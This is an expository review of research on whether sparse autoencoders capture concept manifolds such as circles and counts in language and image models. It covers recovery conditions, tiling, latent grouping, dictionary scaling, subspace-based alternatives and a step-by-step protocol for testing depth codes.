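A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels, but each entry in its dictionary, called a latent, has only one direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied what happens when an SAE has to represent a curve or surface with such entries. They model an activation as a sum of points on a few manifolds:

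$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i),$$

where S is the small set of manifolds active at the moment, $m_i$ is a position on manifold i, and $f_i$ maps that position to a vector. If every manifold is a ray, this reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

An SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of latents can reconstruct every point on it. The group can be no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold spans, which is two for a circle. If the SAE instead uses different latents for different parts of the manifold, it tiles the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling, shattering and dilution. On the clock, the possibilities look like this:

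| Outcome | Latents for the clock | Active at a given count |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Two that span the plane | The same two at every count |
| Shattering | One for each count | Only the latent for that count |
| Dilution | Many with overlapping ranges | Several, in a mixture that changes with the count |

Their recovery theorem gives conditions that guarantee capture. The manifold must lie in a k-dimensional flat space, and exactly k latents must span that space. The absolute cosine similarity between any two dictionary directions must be below 1/(2k − 1). If the SAE also reconstructs the manifold with a small error, an idealized decoder that uses its dictionary captures the manifold with an error of the same order.

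The limit on similarity rules out tiling by assumption. Any k + 1 directions in a k-dimensional space include two with a similarity of at least 1/k, which is above the limit whenever k is at least 2. The theorem therefore applies only if the dictionary has at most k latents in the manifold's k-dimensional space, and it doesn't establish when training will produce such a dictionary.

The idealized decoder also has an advantage over a standard SAE because it can use latents with negative strengths. With only nonnegative strengths, a standard SAE needs at least three latents in the plane to reconstruct a circle around the origin. Two of those directions must have a similarity of at least 0.5, which exceeds the limit of 1/3 for a circle.

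### From synthetic shapes to a language model

Bhalla and colleagues tested these ideas on synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, tori and helices. Each data point was the sum of points on four of these manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 latents and allowed between 3 and 25 to be active at once. They measured how well they could reconstruct each manifold using only as many latents as the manifold has dimensions.

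This score was highest when about four latents were active. With fewer, the SAE used unrelated groups of latents for different parts of a manifold, and with more, it spread each manifold over redundant latents. The manifolds span about 2.6 dimensions on average, so reconstructing four of them exactly takes about ten directions. Four active latents can therefore give the best score without fully capturing most of the manifolds.

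The researchers next trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and examined curves for quantities such as age, temperature, year, day of the week and sentence length. Reconstructions kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions each curve spans, so the SAEs had diluted the curves instead of capturing them. Each latent covered a short stretch of a curve, and several together approximated the curve with straight pieces. On the year curve, some latents responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others encoded the decade.

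Steering with a single latent often fails because the latent's direction suits only one part of the curve, and a large push in that direction moves the activation off the curve.

Small bracket models show a similar pattern. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on two-layer transformers that had learned Dyck-2 or arithmetic expressions with the operators written first. For Dyck-2, they found a latent that was active only above a certain depth, such as 11 when the average depth was 8.3. Such a latent can't represent the full depth by itself. Other latents linked opening brackets to their closing brackets, mostly at shallow depths.

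For arithmetic, one latent was active when the text needed exactly one more expression to be complete. The researchers fixed this latent at zero or at its largest positive or negative value and let the model continue four unfinished texts. This never changed the number of expressions the model added. Other latents may have carried the same count, or the model may not have used this signal. Changing all the count-related latents together would help distinguish these explanations.

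### Grouping latents by when they are active

To recover a whole curve from such an SAE, researchers have to find which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions, but latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues group them by when they are active, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They record each latent as $s_i = 1$ if it is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit

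$$\log p(\mathbf{s}) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_i s_j.$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. After accounting for all the other latents, $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Within a group, capture should give mostly positive values, shattering should give strongly negative values, and dilution should give a mixture. The method uses strong links of either sign to group latents.

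The researchers compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising links and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, separated the three groups best. Similarity of direction failed to separate them. Applied to a whole SAE, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and a previously unknown group for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

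The test covers only nine latents, and mutual exclusion doesn't always indicate a curve. For example, latents for French and German text would rarely be active together, even if no curve connected them. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround, because many latents respond to several things, which makes the groups less distinct.

### When one curve uses up the dictionary

Tiling can also leave fewer latents for everything else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of dividing N latents among features. If feature i occurs with frequency $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, the total loss is

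$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

An ordinary feature can be represented by one latent, and adding a second doesn't reduce the loss. If all features are like this, an SAE with N latents learns the N most common ones. When a feature lies on a curve, however, each extra latent can reduce the loss a little further. Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss on a curve with n latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$ and that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. A small β means that new latents keep reducing the loss even when the curve already has many, and a large α means that frequency falls steeply with i.

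Suppose the most common feature is a curve, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The curve's millionth latent then reduces the loss by about as much as the first latent for the 117,000th most common feature, so an SAE that minimizes its loss would give the curve a million latents before it learned any feature rarer than that.

In a simulation with one curve and β much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. If every feature is such a curve and β is below α, the number of features found grows with dictionary size $N$ as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With the values above, a dictionary ten times as large would find 5.4 times as many features.

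Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody has measured α and β for real features. When they trained small SAEs on points on a circle, the loss kept falling with more latents until dozens covered the circle. When the points' distance from the centre also varied, from 0.5 to 2, the loss soon stopped falling. The circles for days and months in GPT-2 also vary in radius, so SAEs are less likely to devote ever more latents to them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues identified just ten line-position features among 10 million, so the line-position curve doesn't seem to have used up the dictionary either.

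### Learning several dimensions at once

Several methods published in 2026 learn groups of directions instead of single ones. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) introduced one called SASA. On GPT-2, SASA divides 24,576 directions into 4,096 groups of six. For each token, it keeps the 20 groups with the strongest responses and lets the six coefficients in each group vary freely. A penalty during training discourages the use of more dimensions than a group needs.

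Dalili and Mahdavi explain why a standard SAE tends to split a feature that spans several dimensions. If only one direction can be active at a time, with either sign, representing a circle to within 10 percent of its radius takes 16 directions, and to within 1 percent takes 158. Two directions can represent the circle exactly if both can be active at once.

Some SAEs also have a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' strengths, which favours splitting even when two directions are enough. A point of length 1 halfway between two perpendicular directions requires a strength of 0.71 from each, for a total of 1.41. A new latent that points straight at it requires a strength of only 1, so adding it reduces the penalty.

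As the allowed error shrinks, the number of directions needed grows much faster for features with more dimensions, provided that the feature fills a region of its space. A count that follows a curve through six dimensions doesn't, so it needs far fewer directions than a feature that fills a six-dimensional region.

The table compares SASA with the best result from three standard kinds of SAE. Absorption occurs when the main latents for a concept activate weakly or not at all on some examples and other latents activate instead. The concept families are sets such as weekdays, countries and colours.

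| Measure on GPT-2 | SASA | Best standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption, first letters of words | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption, concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Telling members of a family apart | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Model performance kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Predicting activity from a written description | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The result for concept families partly reflects the size of the units, because it compares whole SASA groups with single latents. The test of how well each method tells members of a family apart is fairer, because each method can use at most six directions. SASA's reconstruction is less accurate, and its groups are harder to describe in words.

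In Mistral-7B, one SASA group contains the whole circle of months in order. Removing that group's subspace at layer 8 lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1 to 40.9 percent on prompts that call for a month. Removing the subspace of another month-related group, a weekday group or a random group left that probability between 84.7 and 86.1 percent. These are good controls, but the test measures only whether the model names any month, not whether it names the right one. It therefore shows that the model uses the subspace, but not that it uses the order of the months around the circle.

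*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) presents three similar methods, called block-sparse featurizers. On synthetic sums of known manifolds, a single block of directions recovered a manifold with an average R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a standard SAE. SMixAE and MFA, two other methods that learn multi-dimensional units, scored about 0.71 and 0.38. MFA assumes that each activation comes from one component, so it works poorly when several manifolds add together. Changing it to add its components raised its score to about 0.88. The test favours the block methods because its data follow the model that motivated them.

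Fel and colleagues also measured how many bits it takes to describe activations from DINOv3, an image model. Blocks reduce the number of bits needed to list what is active. Choosing one block out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, whereas choosing three latents out of 3,000 takes about 32. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. Even when blocks could have 16 dimensions, they used only about three on average.

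In InceptionV1, an older image model, separate neurons and SAE latents respond to curved lines at different angles, whereas a single block covered every angle. Fel and colleagues tested their methods only on image models, and they suspect blocks would not suit language directly. None of these methods has been tested on the character-count curve, bracket depth or a stack.

### The case for sparse autoencoders

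Although SAEs divide curves into pieces, they have helped researchers find curves that nobody had specified in advance, such as the character-count curve in Haiku and the circles for days and months in GPT-2. Linear probes and most methods for steering along a curve, by contrast, need labels for the quantity.

An SAE that reconstructs activations accurately must also preserve their geometry, even if it spreads that geometry over many latents. Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs trained on the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Individual latents matched poorly across the SAEs, but each SAE's latents together gave very similar coordinates on a given manifold. Bhalla and colleagues therefore attribute many reported SAE failures to interpreting latents one at a time.

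This defence is convincing for discovery but weaker for explanation. Researchers still have to decide which latents belong together, and a low average reconstruction error can hide a poor reconstruction of a rare quantity. When Menon and colleagues replaced a Dyck-2 model's activations with SAE reconstructions, at most about half of the generated strings were valid on average, even in the best setup. An SAE can suggest where a model represents a count, but researchers need an intervention to test whether the model uses that representation.

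### How to test a suspected count or depth code

Each of the following steps guards against a different mistake. Bracket depth serves as the example, but the same steps work for other counts.

1. Vary depth separately from length and token identity. Compare the same token, such as `(`, at the same position but at different depths. In strings made only of brackets, depth and position are always both odd or both even, so the texts need some neutral filler tokens. Without this step, researchers could mistake a code for position, or for particular tokens, for a code for depth.

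2. Fit the same probe to an untrained network with the same architecture. This comparison prevents researchers from concluding that training created a depth code when random attention alone makes depth readable.

3. Average the activations for each depth and compare the distances between the averages, with and without depth 0. On an evenly spaced line, depths 1 and 7 are six times as far apart as depths 1 and 2. On the clock, the ratio is only 3.9. A good linear probe could otherwise pass for proof of a straight code, and one outlying average for proof of an ordered one.

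4. Remove the leading dimension of these averages, then the leading two, three and so on. At each stage, also remove random subspaces that contain the same amount of variance. Removing too few dimensions can make a code look unused, as on the clock. Without matched random subspaces, general damage to the network can look like the loss of depth.

5. Move the activation to the average for another depth and run the remaining layers. The model should then predict brackets as if the depth had changed. Repeat this along a straight path, and at points off the curve that give the same reading on a linear probe. If all of them have the same effect, the model may be using only the straight part of the code. This step prevents researchers from concluding that the bend matters just because removing the whole subspace does damage.

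6. Fit the code on depths 1 to 8 and test it on depths 9 to 16, after checking that the model itself still handles those depths. A magnitude along one direction should keep growing, whereas a circular code would return to earlier values and other curved codes might flatten out. A code that works only within the fitted range could otherwise pass for a general counter. If the old readout fails, fit a new one on the greater depths before concluding that the model has lost count.
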